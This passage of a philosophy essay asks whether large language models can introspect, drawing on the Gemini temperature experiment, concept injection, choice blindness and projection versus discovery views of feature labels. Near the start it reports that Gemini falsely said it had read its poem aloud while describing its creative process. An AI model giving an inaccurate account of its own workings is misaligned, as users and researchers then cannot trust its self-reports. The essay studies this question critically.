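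In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links the state to the report. When they asked Google's Gemini to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process, it wrote that it had read the poem aloud several times, which was plainly an imitation of what human poets say. They also asked an earlier Gemini model whether its temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it picks words, was high or low. At a low setting, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, described the sentence as plain and factual, and answered "low". At a high setting, it wrote a wild line about "relentless hordes" and answered "high". The setting shaped the sentence and the sentence led to the answer, so they count even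 this indirect route as minimal introspection, though they note that the model isn't always right.

I think their definition is reasonable, but a report can satisfy it without giving the model any special authority. Any reader who knew what temperature does could have made the same judgement from the same sentence. The temperature case also has a known right answer, because the experimenters chose the number. In concept injection they choose the direction, but whether "ocean" is the right name for it is still an open question. If the model answers "ocean", that shows only that its label matches the researchers'.

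Psychologists have the same trouble with human reports. In the choice-blindness experiments that Šekrst and Geld describe, people chose the more attractive of two faces, then researchers secretly swapped the photographs. Many participants didn't notice, and explained why they had preferred a face they had rejected. The researchers could tell that these explanations were wrong because they had a separate record of each choice. Concept injection has a similar advantage over asking a model about itself, because researchers have a separate record of the concept they injected.

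### Can the model's own report settle the content?

Šekrst and Geld hold that a self-report is evidence about a state only if the state caused the report and the report is about the state. An NLA clearly meets the first condition, because the activation leads to the text. But a cough also has a cause, and it isn't a statement about the lungs. For a report to meet the second condition, its truth must depend on the facts about the state, so that something observable would be different if the report were false.

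A projection theorist can say that these methods only move the projection into the machine. The verbaliser learned how to write descriptions from Claude's guesses, and a model that reports a thought about the ocean uses a word it learned from people. Quine's proxy functions apply here too. An interpreter who thinks the bridge feature is about a file on the bridge can take "I notice a thought about the bridge" to be about the file as well, and the model's answer will never contradict her.

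The experiments still count against the cruder form of her view, that the labels come only from the interpreter. If that were true, editing "rewarded" to "penalised" would not change the model's numbers in the way the edit predicts. The frequent errors are also compatible with the discovery view, since a report can be wrong only if there is something for it to be wrong about. But a defender of the discovery view has to test the model's labels in the same way as anyone else's.

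Self-labeling helps the conferral view most, because a model's own report can affect its output, unlike a label that researchers attach. Once the model has written that it notices a thought about the ocean, those words become part of the input from which it generates the rest of its text, and it may plan around them. The label can have these effects without any outside interpreter using it.

But the effects come after the report. Suppose a woman wakes up uneasy and decides she is worried about tomorrow's exam, when the real cause is last night's quarrel with her brother. She gets up and studies, and by noon she really is worried about the exam. Her label helped cause that worry, but it was wrong about the feeling she woke up with. Similarly, a model that acts on its own label might make the label true of its later states. That would not change the content of the activation that prompted the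 report, and the report could still have been wrong about it.
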